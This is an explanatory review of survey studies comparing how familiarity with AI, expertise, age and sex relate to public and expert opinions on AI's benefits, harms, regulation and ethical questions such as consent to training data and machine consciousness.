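People with technical training are more supportive of AI, but there is little evidence on whether they worry less. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, 58% of Americans with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without (cited in Dreksler et al.). Similarly, O'Shaughnessy et al. (2023, cited in Palm et al.) found that graduate students in a computer science or analytics programme were more confident and positive about AI than the US public.

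Neither result isolates the effect of the training. People who choose to study computer science probably liked computers beforehand. They are also younger and more often male than the general population, and support for AI varies with both age and sex. The 2018 survey's "programming experience" category is also broad, and could cover anything from a career in machine learning to one school project.

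About two in five respondents to the Melbourne survey reported some AI-related training or education, which would include a short course at work. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, using online panels that matched each country on age, gender and region. People with more training and knowledge used AI more, trusted it more and were more accepting of it, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In their model of trust in AI, however, the strongest influence was confidence in laws, safeguards and the institutions that use AI, followed by the benefits people expected.

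People can trust AI and still worry about it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same survey, report that 68% of respondents felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so many must have felt both.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies use different scales, which makes their results look more different than they are. The standard formula r = t / √(t² + df) converts each result to an approximate correlation, where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error and df is close to the number of people in the study. For the link between test scores and fear in Tully and colleagues' Prolific study, t = −3.56 and df = 998, so r = −3.56 / √(12.7 + 998) ≈ −0.11.

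The table below applies this formula to the surveys by Palm and colleagues (chatbot use) and Tully and colleagues (tested knowledge). The figure for self-rated knowledge is the correlation Travis M. reported. The chatbot use results are approximate and, unlike the others, include controls.

| Type of familiarity | Opinion | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot use | Concern about eight developments | about −0.1 |
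| Self-rated knowledge | Concern about 16 harms | −0.06 |
| Tested knowledge | Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.11 |
| Chatbot use | Support for developing AI | about 0.3 |
| Tested knowledge | Willingness to use AI products | −0.07 |
| Tested knowledge | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.32 |

All three correlations with worry are negative and very small. Each accounts for roughly 1% or less of the differences in worry between people, calculated by squaring the correlation. Across the studies, people more familiar with AI are, if anything, slightly less worried about it in general, though the result for self-rated knowledge could be due to chance.

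Chatbot users are much more enthusiastic about AI than non-users, but people who score well on knowledge tests are less enthusiastic than people who score badly. Both can be true because users and knowledgeable people are often different people. In a study of 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, Tully and colleagues found that those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

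Use and knowledge may also affect enthusiasm for AI in different ways. Regular users have presumably found AI helpful, or they would have stopped using it. People who know how AI works have less reason to be amazed by it, and may also know more about where it goes wrong. For example, a nurse who uses a chatbot every day to write up her notes might love it without knowing how it works, while a statistician might know exactly how it works and prefer to write his own reports. Neither is necessarily very worried about AI, though the statistician may still object strongly to facial recognition.

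The same person can be worried and enthusiastic about AI, which is why the people with low test scores could be both more afraid of it and more willing to use it.

It also matters whether researchers test people's knowledge or ask people to rate their own. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries using an index of AI talent that includes AI jobs, programming activity and coursework. People in countries with more talent were less positive about AI products. Each doubling of the index was associated with a drop of about 6 percentage points in the average share of people who agreed with four positive statements about AI. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that three-quarters of people in emerging economies believed they could use AI effectively and 57% trusted AI systems, compared with half and 39% in advanced economies. These findings seem to conflict, but they may not,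 because a country can have few AI engineers and many people who feel confident using a chatbot.

### How age, sex and education can create or hide a link

Age, sex and education can distort the link between familiarity and worry if they are related to both. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 70% of the men and 30% of the women use chatbots. Whether or not they use chatbots, 40% of the men and 60% of the women are worried about AI. The 1,000 users are 700 men, of whom 280 are worried, and 300 women, of whom 180 are worried, so 46% of users are worried. Among the 1,000 non-users, 120 men and 420 women are worried, which is 54%. Users are 8 percentage points less likely to be worried only because most of them are men.

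Age can also hide a real link. Suppose that chatbot users are 10 points less worried than non-users of the same age, but that younger people both use chatbots more and worry more:

| Age | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | 700 | 385 (55%) | 300 | 195 (65%) |
| 50 and over | 300 | 90 (30%) | 700 | 280 (40%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 475 (47.5%) | 1,000 | 475 (47.5%) |

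Users and non-users are equally worried overall, but among people of the same age they differ by 10 points.

These numbers are invented, but the problem affects the real studies. Palm and colleagues collected their respondents' ages but don't list age among the variables in their regression results, so they may not have controlled for it. In August 2024, three months after their survey, young Americans used chatbots far more than older ones and were less concerned about AI. Leaving out age would therefore probably make chatbot use seem to reduce concern more than it does. Young adults have since become nearly as concerned as the oldest group, so leaving out age could now have a different effect.

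Journalists and pollsters can easily confuse the effects of age with those of familiarity with AI. CBS News, in *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), suggested that younger people might be less likely to expect job losses because they were more familiar with AI. That may be right, but younger people differ from older people in many other ways. To test this, pollsters would have to compare people of the same age who use AI to different degrees.

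Controlling for other factors can weaken or strengthen a result. Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that the link between AI talent and attitudes shrank by about 40% after they controlled for each country's level of human development, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Richer countries have more AI specialists and are also less positive about AI products. In the study of 401 online workers, the link between test scores and past use became slightly stronger when they controlled for gender, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology.

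*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how worry varies with age, sex and education. It analyses the answers of 5,255 US adults to nine questions in Pew's probability-sample survey of August 2024. Six of the questions were about specific concerns, such as job losses and AI impersonating people, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

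Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population contains a few groups that nobody can observe directly, each with its own typical pattern of answers. It then finds the group sizes and patterns that make the actual answers most probable. Rafe and colleagues settled on four groups:

- 29% were extremely concerned about almost everything.
- 43% were mostly very concerned.
- 17.5% were mostly somewhat concerned.
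- 11% had little concern on many questions and were the most excited about AI.

Choosing four groups was partly a matter of judgement, because models with more groups fitted the data better but had some groups that were too small to be useful.

Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the "very concerned" one. Education did not significantly predict which group people were in. Palm and colleagues and Travis M. also found no link between education and concern. Together, the demographic and political traits explained very little about who was in which group.

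University-educated people have more AI training and use AI more, as Gillespie and colleagues found, but they are not noticeably more or less worried, so education is unlikely to create much of a link between familiarity and worry. Education could still distort results about enthusiasm. In Palm and colleagues' survey, more educated people were more supportive of developing AI, so part of the large gap in enthusiasm between Americans with and without programming experience may come from education. Sex is more likely than education to distort results about worry, because women are more concerned in most of these surveys and, according to research that Palm and colleagues cite, have been slower to adopt AI.

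### Strength of opinion

None of these studies measured how certain people were of their views. The closest evidence on familiarity is YouGov's 2023 poll of UK adults, in which the people who claimed the most understanding were also the likeliest to take a side. The two middle groups, which Dreksler and colleagues also report, fit the same pattern:

| Claimed understanding | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neither |
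| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None at all | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Not very much | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| A fair amount | 27% | 37% | 36% |
| A great deal | 40% | 43% | 17% |

Between the lowest and highest levels of claimed understanding, optimism rose by 35 points and pessimism by 15, so people who claimed more understanding were less negative on balance. But these figures include no controls. Confident people may claim to understand most subjects and also have opinions about them, which would produce the same pattern even if knowledge had no effect.

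Rafe and colleagues' study of the four groups measures how extreme people's answers were. Compared with 30- to 49-year-olds, people aged 65 and over had about half the odds of being in the least concerned group instead of the "very concerned" one, and about 0.7 times the odds of being in the most concerned group. Older people were thus less likely to be at either extreme, which an average level of concern would not show. The analysis included no measure of awareness, use or knowledge of AI, so it could not show whether people more familiar with AI were more likely to hold extreme views.

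Clearer Thinking's data could help to show whether knowledge of AI makes people's views on its risks more extreme. Travis M. tested only average concern, which can stay flat while views move toward both extremes. Researchers would need to compare the spread of concern scores at each level of knowledge. If knowledge makes views more extreme, the spread should be wider among people who know more.

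## Experts and the public asked the same questions about benefits and harms

Surveys of the public include too few people with deep technical training to show what that group thinks, so four research teams compared the answers of AI experts and the public to the same questions. In all four comparisons, the experts expected much more good from AI than the public did. The two groups were closer on harms, and on some harms they agreed.

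Each team defined an expert in its own way:

- Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI-related conferences between August and October.
- O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and compared them with the UK public of 2023. The researchers had all posted AI papers on an online repository since 2020.
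- Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,352 scientists at US institutions who had published AI research between 2010 and 2020. The comparison group was 2,700 US adults whom Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, had surveyed in early 2020.
- Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public.

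### Overall outlook

The table shows some of Pew's results. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Pew's question | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
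| Expect a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The public was often unsure, but this explains little of the gap between the public and the experts. Asked about personal benefit, 33% of the public and 9% of the experts were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 36% of the public and 84% of the experts expected to benefit, so excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap only from 52 points to 48.

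Experts were no more optimistic than the public on some questions. About three-quarters of each group expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, and 62% of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Only about one in ten in each group thought AI would be good for elections.

O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap in general outlook. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the UK public. The risks were greater in the view of 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public.

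### Benefits and harms separately

Pew's question about concern and excitement cannot show whether experts see more benefit than the public does, less harm, or both. In each group 38% felt equally concerned and excited, so the gap between the groups in the share who were more excited had to be the same size as the gap in the share who were more concerned, at 36 points each. Separate questions about benefits and harms are more useful for this.

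Bao asked scientists to rate how likely each of ten possible consequences of AI was, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The public had rated the same ten in 2020.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
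| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen social inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

On average, the scientists rated the five benefits 0.9 points higher than the public did. The two groups' average ratings for the five risks differed by only 0.02 points.

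The UK comparison had similar results. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked about negative impacts, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was worse customer service for the public and less social interaction for the researchers.

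Brauner and colleagues found less agreement on harm. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs", and each person rated a random 15 of them on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating for usefulness was 15 among experts and −5 among the public, and the average for risk was 19 among experts and 35 among the public. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. Whether someone was an expert explains about 3% of the variation in usefulness ratings and 2% in risk ratings.

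The different questions may explain why the German experts saw less risk than the public while the American scientists did not. Bao asked how likely a harm was, and Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each development would be for the respondent personally. Experts may expect AI to displace many workers without expecting to be among them. This fits Pew's finding that experts were much less likely than the public to expect personal harm. It counts against this explanation that Brauner and colleagues also asked about the risk to society and got answers so similar to those about personal risk that they left the societal answers out of the analysis.

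Experts might see more benefit partly because AI has been more useful to them. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 98% of the experts it surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. Among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Both groups can learn about fake videos and stolen data from the news, which may be why they agree more about harms. But optimists may also be more likely to choose careers in AI, and many experts earn their living from it. None of the four studies can separate these explanations.

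### Regulation and control

Experts were much more optimistic than the public, but their views on regulation were similar. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), 56% of Pew's experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public) or that US companies would develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%).

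Experts also wanted more control over how AI was used in their lives (57%, compared with 55% of the public). Fewer experts (46%) than members of the public (59%) felt they had little or no control over whether it was used. Experts were also twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had, at 38%. A quarter of the public did not know how much control they wanted.

How useful people think AI is may affect their views on using it more than their views on regulating it. *What governs attitudes towards AI* compares 3,524 US adults with 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. The benefits people saw in AI influenced their attitudes to its use but not to its governance. If that is also true of Pew's respondents, it would explain how experts could be so much more excited about AI than the public and still want similar rules.

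Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. The business experts may know more about what companies do, or they may be inclined to trust their employers.

### Researchers' greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI, then sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was less common (3.4%). O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers depend mostly on how people use it.

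The 3.4% figure probably understates how many researchers were most worried about losing control of advanced AI. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group wrote about controlling future AI or aligning it with human values. The separate categories were "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers fell into more than one category and some "safety" answers may have been about other dangers.

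The 12% figure is low, but respondents had to choose their greatest worry, and only 7% of researchers named jobs. The figure therefore does not conflict with the probability estimates that researchers give in other surveys. The public did not answer this question, so it can't show whether they are more or less focused on extinction than researchers.

### Mixed views and extreme ones

Experts could hold stronger opinions than the public in two ways. They could be more one-sided, with more enthusiasts and more pessimists, or they could be surer that AI will bring both large benefits and large harms. Bao tested this with latent class analysis, which Rafe and colleagues used to find groups with similar answers. A rating was "high" if a person thought a consequence was at least "likely".

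Bao and two co-authors published a later version of the study in 2025. The table below gives its figures as quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues. The group descriptions are approximate.

| Group | Scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive (high benefits, lower risks) | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical (high risks, lower benefits) | 9.5% | 25.3% |
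| Ambiguous (middling on both) | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent (low on both) | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The same share of scientists and the public, 30%, held one-sided views, either positive or sceptical. Most of these scientists were positive, while most of these members of the public were sceptical. The main difference is that far more scientists expected both high risks and high benefits, and far fewer had middling or low expectations of both.

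Bao's earlier analysis, which sorted the two samples separately, supports only part of this result. In it, 41% of scientists and 29% of the public were ambivalent, so scientists were still more likely to expect both benefits and harms. But 44% of scientists were one-sided (23% supportive and 21% sceptical), compared with 33% of the public (all sceptical). Bao warned that separate analyses make the groups hard to compare and suggested sorting both samples together in future.

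"Ambivalent" may also mislead, because these scientists were not necessarily torn or undecided. The group would include someone who is sure that AI will improve health care and equally sure that it will give a few companies too much power. The ambivalent scientists were almost as worried as the sceptical ones about the unintended consequences of AI, and 78% of them wanted citizens to have a say in regulating it.

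The German data also suggest that experts are better able to see AI as both risky and useful. Members of the public who thought AI riskier generally thought it less useful, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two ratings. Among the experts, the correlation was only −0.30.

Experts' ratings also varied more from one possible development to another. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts thought it very likely that criminals would misuse AI (90, compared with 68 among the public) and that AI would improve our health (69 and 20), and very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76 and −20). They rated some developments riskier than the public did, such as AI dividing society (58 and 47), and others much less risky, such as self-driving cars (−11 and 36).

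Some of this contrast could be due to chance, because about 25 experts rated each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, and averages of smaller groups vary more. The standard deviation of the 71 average likelihood ratings is about 39 points for experts and 29 for the public. Removing the variation expected by chance lowers the experts' figure only to about 36, so most of the difference is probably real.

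The experts' average likelihood ratings for different developments were further apart than the public's, mainly because experts agreed more with one another about which developments were likely. The public's more varied answers partly cancelled out in the averages. Individual experts did not give much more extreme answers than members of the public, and the standard deviation of individual ratings was 67 points in both groups.

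O'Donovan and colleagues argue that researchers close to AI are less certain about it than people further from it, but their comparison with the public does not support this. On a question about copyright, for example, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Researchers may be less certain than company leaders and commentators, but the survey did not compare these groups.

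Following the news may also affect scientists' views. In Bao's sample, scientists who paid more attention to political news saw more risk in AI but no less benefit, and those who paid more attention to science news saw slightly more of both. These links are weak, and scientists who were already worried about AI may read more political news.

### Differences between men and women

The gap in outlook between men and women was wider among Pew's experts than among the public. Of the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. In the expert group, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI, while 11% of men and 24% of women were more concerned than excited.

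Most AI experts are men, so part of the gap between experts and the public could be a gap between men and women. In Pew's figures, 63% of male experts, 36% of female experts and 56% of all experts were positive, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure for experts would fall to about 50%, and the gap with the public would shrink only from 39 points to about 33. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public.

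Men also made up 81% of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' sample and 79% of the scientists in Bao's. Brauner and colleagues' experts were much younger than their public sample, with median ages of about 37 and 51, and the comparison did not adjust for age or sex.

### Who replied, and when

As in other expert surveys, response rates were low. Bao emailed 29,655 scientists and 8% responded. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analyzed are 4.3% of those invited. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and asked them to forward the invitation.

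Bao checked for bias by comparing scientists who replied at once with those who replied only after reminders, and found few differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot show how the 92% who never replied would have answered.

The gap on benefits seems unlikely to come entirely from who replied. Suppose that only 57% of all AI researchers thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, the same share as the UK public. Researchers with that view would then have to be about five times as likely to reply as the others for 87% of replies to be positive, since (87/13) ÷ (57/43) ≈ 5. A survey about AI's social effects may also attract critics of AI, which would bias the replies in the opposite direction.

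The agreement on harms is less secure because a small bias could create it. If 60% of Pew's experts were actually highly concerned about inaccurate information, but the concerned experts were 1.6 times as likely to reply as the rest, Pew would have found about 70%.

More than three-quarters of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worked in universities or research organisations, and engineers who do not publish are again mostly missing. The researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample came only from the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of the others.

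Bao's two surveys were two years apart, and both predate ChatGPT. The public may now see more risk than it did in 2020, since worry jumped in Pew's 2023 polls. But the University of Wisconsin-Madison's October 2025 survey of US adults showed similar trends to its 2022 report.

Pew surveyed experts and the public at about the same time, so a difference in timing does not distort its comparison. The public's answer has barely changed since then. The experts' answers predate two years of rapid progress in AI, and their views may have changed more.

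## Experts and the public on ethical questions

People who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about what is right. Two musicians might both expect AI to write excellent songs but differ on whether training a model on every song on the internet is fair or theft. Four studies asked experts and the public ethical questions. Some were about values, such as whether privacy matters more than accuracy, and others were about facts that moral judgements depend on, such as whether a machine could ever suffer.

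### Consent to training data

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, images and video, much of it copied from the web without asking the people who made it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report a 2025 survey of 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI) and 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 64% opposed letting companies train models this way and 31% were in favour, compared with 90% and 4% of the public.

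Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views on copyright, but their question was about using "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without "explicit informed consent". Someone who objects to a company using their holiday videos would say no even if they had never thought about copyright. The answers are therefore better evidence of views on consent than on copyright.

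A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 76 practitioners, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Loakman and Lin recruited an opt-in sample through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-swapping website, and most respondents were European. Only 33% of their practitioners and 10% of their public sample had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of Pew's experts and 17% of its public sample. People with a grievance against AI may have been more likely to take part, which would raise opposition in both groups.

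### Whether a machine can create or feel

Loakman and Lin also asked about creativity, consciousness and rights. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongest no) to 5 (strongest yes).

| Question | Practitioners | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is AI capable of being creative? | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Is AI capable of generating art? | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Is AI capable of thinking and being conscious? | 2.2 | 1.4 |
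| Will an AI system ever need protections similar to human rights? | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Both groups leaned towards no on every question, the public more firmly. The gap was widest on creativity, where 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners gave the firmest no. Part of this gap may come from different definitions of "creative". A practitioner who applies the word to any new and useful combination of ideas can say yes without thinking that the model meant anything by it.

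The question about consciousness has a similar problem, because it combines two questions. Someone might accept that a theorem-proving program thinks but deny that it feels anything.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked about feeling more precisely. They defined an AI system as having subjective experience if it perceives and feels things from its own perspective, for example by seeing, hearing or feeling pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 US adults from the online panel Prolific, matched to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and party. About 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part.

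| Median estimate | AI researchers | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an AI system has subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that one will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that one will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that none ever will | 10% | 25% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they made. Disagreement within each group was much larger than disagreement between the two groups. The middle half of estimates for 2100 ran from 30% to 95% among researchers and from 24% to 95% among the public.

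The study is also one of the few to measure strength of opinion directly. Researchers rated their confidence in their own forecasts at an average of 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the public rated theirs at 53. Publishing AI research had apparently not made people surer of their views on this subject. AI research may not be the relevant expertise, since it is mainly philosophers and neuroscientists who study consciousness.

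In 2024, 59% of the public and 40% of the researchers thought an AI system probably already had intelligence, which the survey defined as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. But 52% of the public thought AI would never have emotions, compared with 26% of the researchers.

The public was also more likely than the researchers to think that a machine would need subjective experience to do certain jobs as well as a skilled human. For therapists, 68% of the public and 43% of the researchers thought so, and for judges, 61% and 33%. If AI systems come to match skilled human therapists, people who hold this view will have to give it up or conclude that the systems have subjective experience.

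### What people would owe a machine that feels

People's doubts about whether AI can feel make it hard to tell what they think it would deserve if it could. Dreksler and colleagues avoided this problem by asking respondents to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. The table shows the shares who agreed that such a system should have certain rights and duties.

| Such an AI system should... | AI researchers | Public |
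| --- | --- | --- |
| have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 57% | 48% |
| receive care and protection, as pets do | 48% | 55% |
| have "computing rights", such as access to energy and updates | 35% | 49% |
| have some civil and political rights | 29% | 36% |
| be accountable for its actions | 74% | 77% |

Researchers and the public were both more willing to give such a system duties than rights, and they differed significantly on only one of the nine statements of this kind, the one about computing rights. Loakman and Lin's respondents were much less willing to grant AI protections, and only about 20% of their practitioners leaned towards thinking that AI would ever need protections similar to human rights. The surveys differ in wording and samples, but some of that reluctance probably comes from doubt that AI will ever feel, and some from the high standard implied by "human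 rights".

The two groups did differ on how much intelligence contributes to a being's moral importance. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal), researchers gave it an average weight of 1.6 and the public gave it 2.3. The averages for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain were nearly equal, at 2.9 for researchers and 2.8 for the public. People who build intelligent systems may be less inclined to think that intelligence alone earns a being any moral consideration.

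The public and the researchers disagreed much more about whether to build AI with subjective experience. They differed significantly on eight of the 12 statements about what governments and developers should do, and the public was more cautious on all eight. For example, 41% of the public and 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never build such AI. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate it now, compared with 41% of the researchers.

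Some of this caution may reflect fear for humans rather than concern for the AI. In the same survey, 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot separate the two motives.

### Ranking values

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the values that people want developers to put first. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 743 people recruited by the survey company Qualtrics to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks), and 175 self-described AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter. After people who failed attention checks were removed, 516, 607 and 140 respondents remained.

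Respondents chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. In the US sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers mostly agreed, though fewer chose accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often.

Respondents then rated seven of the values one at a time in specific situations, such as a bank using AI to predict who will repay a loan. On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the public did, including fairness. The two results are compatible because practitioners can rate every value lower than the public does and still rank fairness higher, if the gap is smallest for fairness.

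In the last task, participants had to choose between two values, such as privacy and performance when a hospital's developers could make a diagnosis more accurate by collecting more sensitive data. Majorities in all three groups chose privacy over performance, and safety over both autonomy and transparency. The groups disagreed most about fairness and performance. The US sample was almost evenly split, while practitioners and crowdworkers leaned more towards fairness.

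### Trust in institutions and military work

Experts and the public have differed more sharply over who should control AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compares the answers of 524 researchers, surveyed in September and October 2019, with those that 2,000 US adults gave to Zhang and Dafoe in 2018. The researchers had all had papers accepted at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents rated their trust in organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal), and the importance of managing various problems, also from 0 to 3.

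| Average rating from 0 to 3 | Researchers | US public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The US military was among the institutions the public trusted most, while researchers working in the United States rated their trust in it below "not too much". The researchers gave their highest ratings to scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations. The wording of the trust questions differed slightly between the surveys, but probably not enough to reverse the order.

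Both groups trusted Facebook least of the American technology companies, and both placed data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important problems. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so their ratings of individual companies are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI, for instance, was among the companies researchers trusted relatively more, only months after it announced that it would no longer be purely a non-profit.

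Researchers distrusted the military, but they opposed some military uses of AI much more than others. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or military logistics (6%). Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

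A year before the survey, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's work on analysing images for the US Department of Defense, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. Among the researchers, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it. Zhang and colleagues do not compare these figures with public answers, so the nearest comparison between the two groups is their trust in the military.

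### Knowledge, self-interest and demographics

Experts may answer ethical questions differently because they know more, because their work gives them a stake in the answer, or because they are different kinds of people. None of the four studies can fully separate these explanations, but each offers some evidence.

Technical knowledge seems to explain little of the difference in values. Jakesch and colleagues asked everyone how familiar they were with machine learning, and the answers did not predict any of the seven importance ratings or any of the five choices between values. Familiarity with research on how people use products did predict higher ratings for several values. Perhaps watching users struggle with a system shapes a person's priorities more than knowing how the system works. However, participants rated their own familiarity in both cases.

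Loakman and Lin similarly found no significant difference between the answers of public respondents who worked in technology outside AI, about 30% of the public sample, and those of the rest. This is evidence against a general "tech worker" attitude, but it is little evidence about the effect of knowing AI in depth. Loakman and Lin still conclude that the public needs to be better informed, though their survey does not show that better-informed people would change their minds about consent.

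The case that self-interest shapes practitioners' views is strongest on training data. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find it slow and expensive to get permission, and that faster research can help their careers. But they did not ask respondents about income or whether their own work depended on such data. Nearly two-thirds of the practitioners also opposed a practice that much of their field relies on.

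Other researchers have also supported limits on their own work. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Agreeing with this in a survey does not commit researchers to act on it, and neither does saying that they would resign.

In a small experiment, Dreksler and colleagues asked people to imagine working at a technology company and believing that its largest AI model had subjective experience. With no further information, 54% of researchers and 42% of the public supported the project. When the description said that the company had no safeguards against painful experiences for the AI, support fell to 22% among researchers and 21% among the public. The larger drop among researchers suggests that they did not simply want to keep building.

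Demographic differences explain part of the gap between practitioners and the public. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, women and black respondents rated most of the values as more important, and both groups were underrepresented among practitioners. Women rated the importance of privacy 0.04 higher than men did, and black respondents rated it 0.046 higher than white respondents did, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. The practitioner sample had 12 percentage points fewer women and about 13 points fewer black respondents than the US sample. These differences would lower the practitioners' average by 0.12 × 0.04 + 0.13 × 0.046, or about 0.011. After controls, practitioners' ratings were still 0.08 lower, so the two traits account for about 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.08), or 12%, of the privacy gap. Jakesch and colleagues report about 15% for the values in general.

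Gender balance would probably explain more of the gap in other expert samples. Women made up 40% of these practitioners but only 10% of the researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues. With 10% women, the same calculation attributes about 22% of the gap to gender balance. Most of the gap would still be unexplained, and it could come from professional culture, self-interest or the kind of person who answers a call on Twitter.

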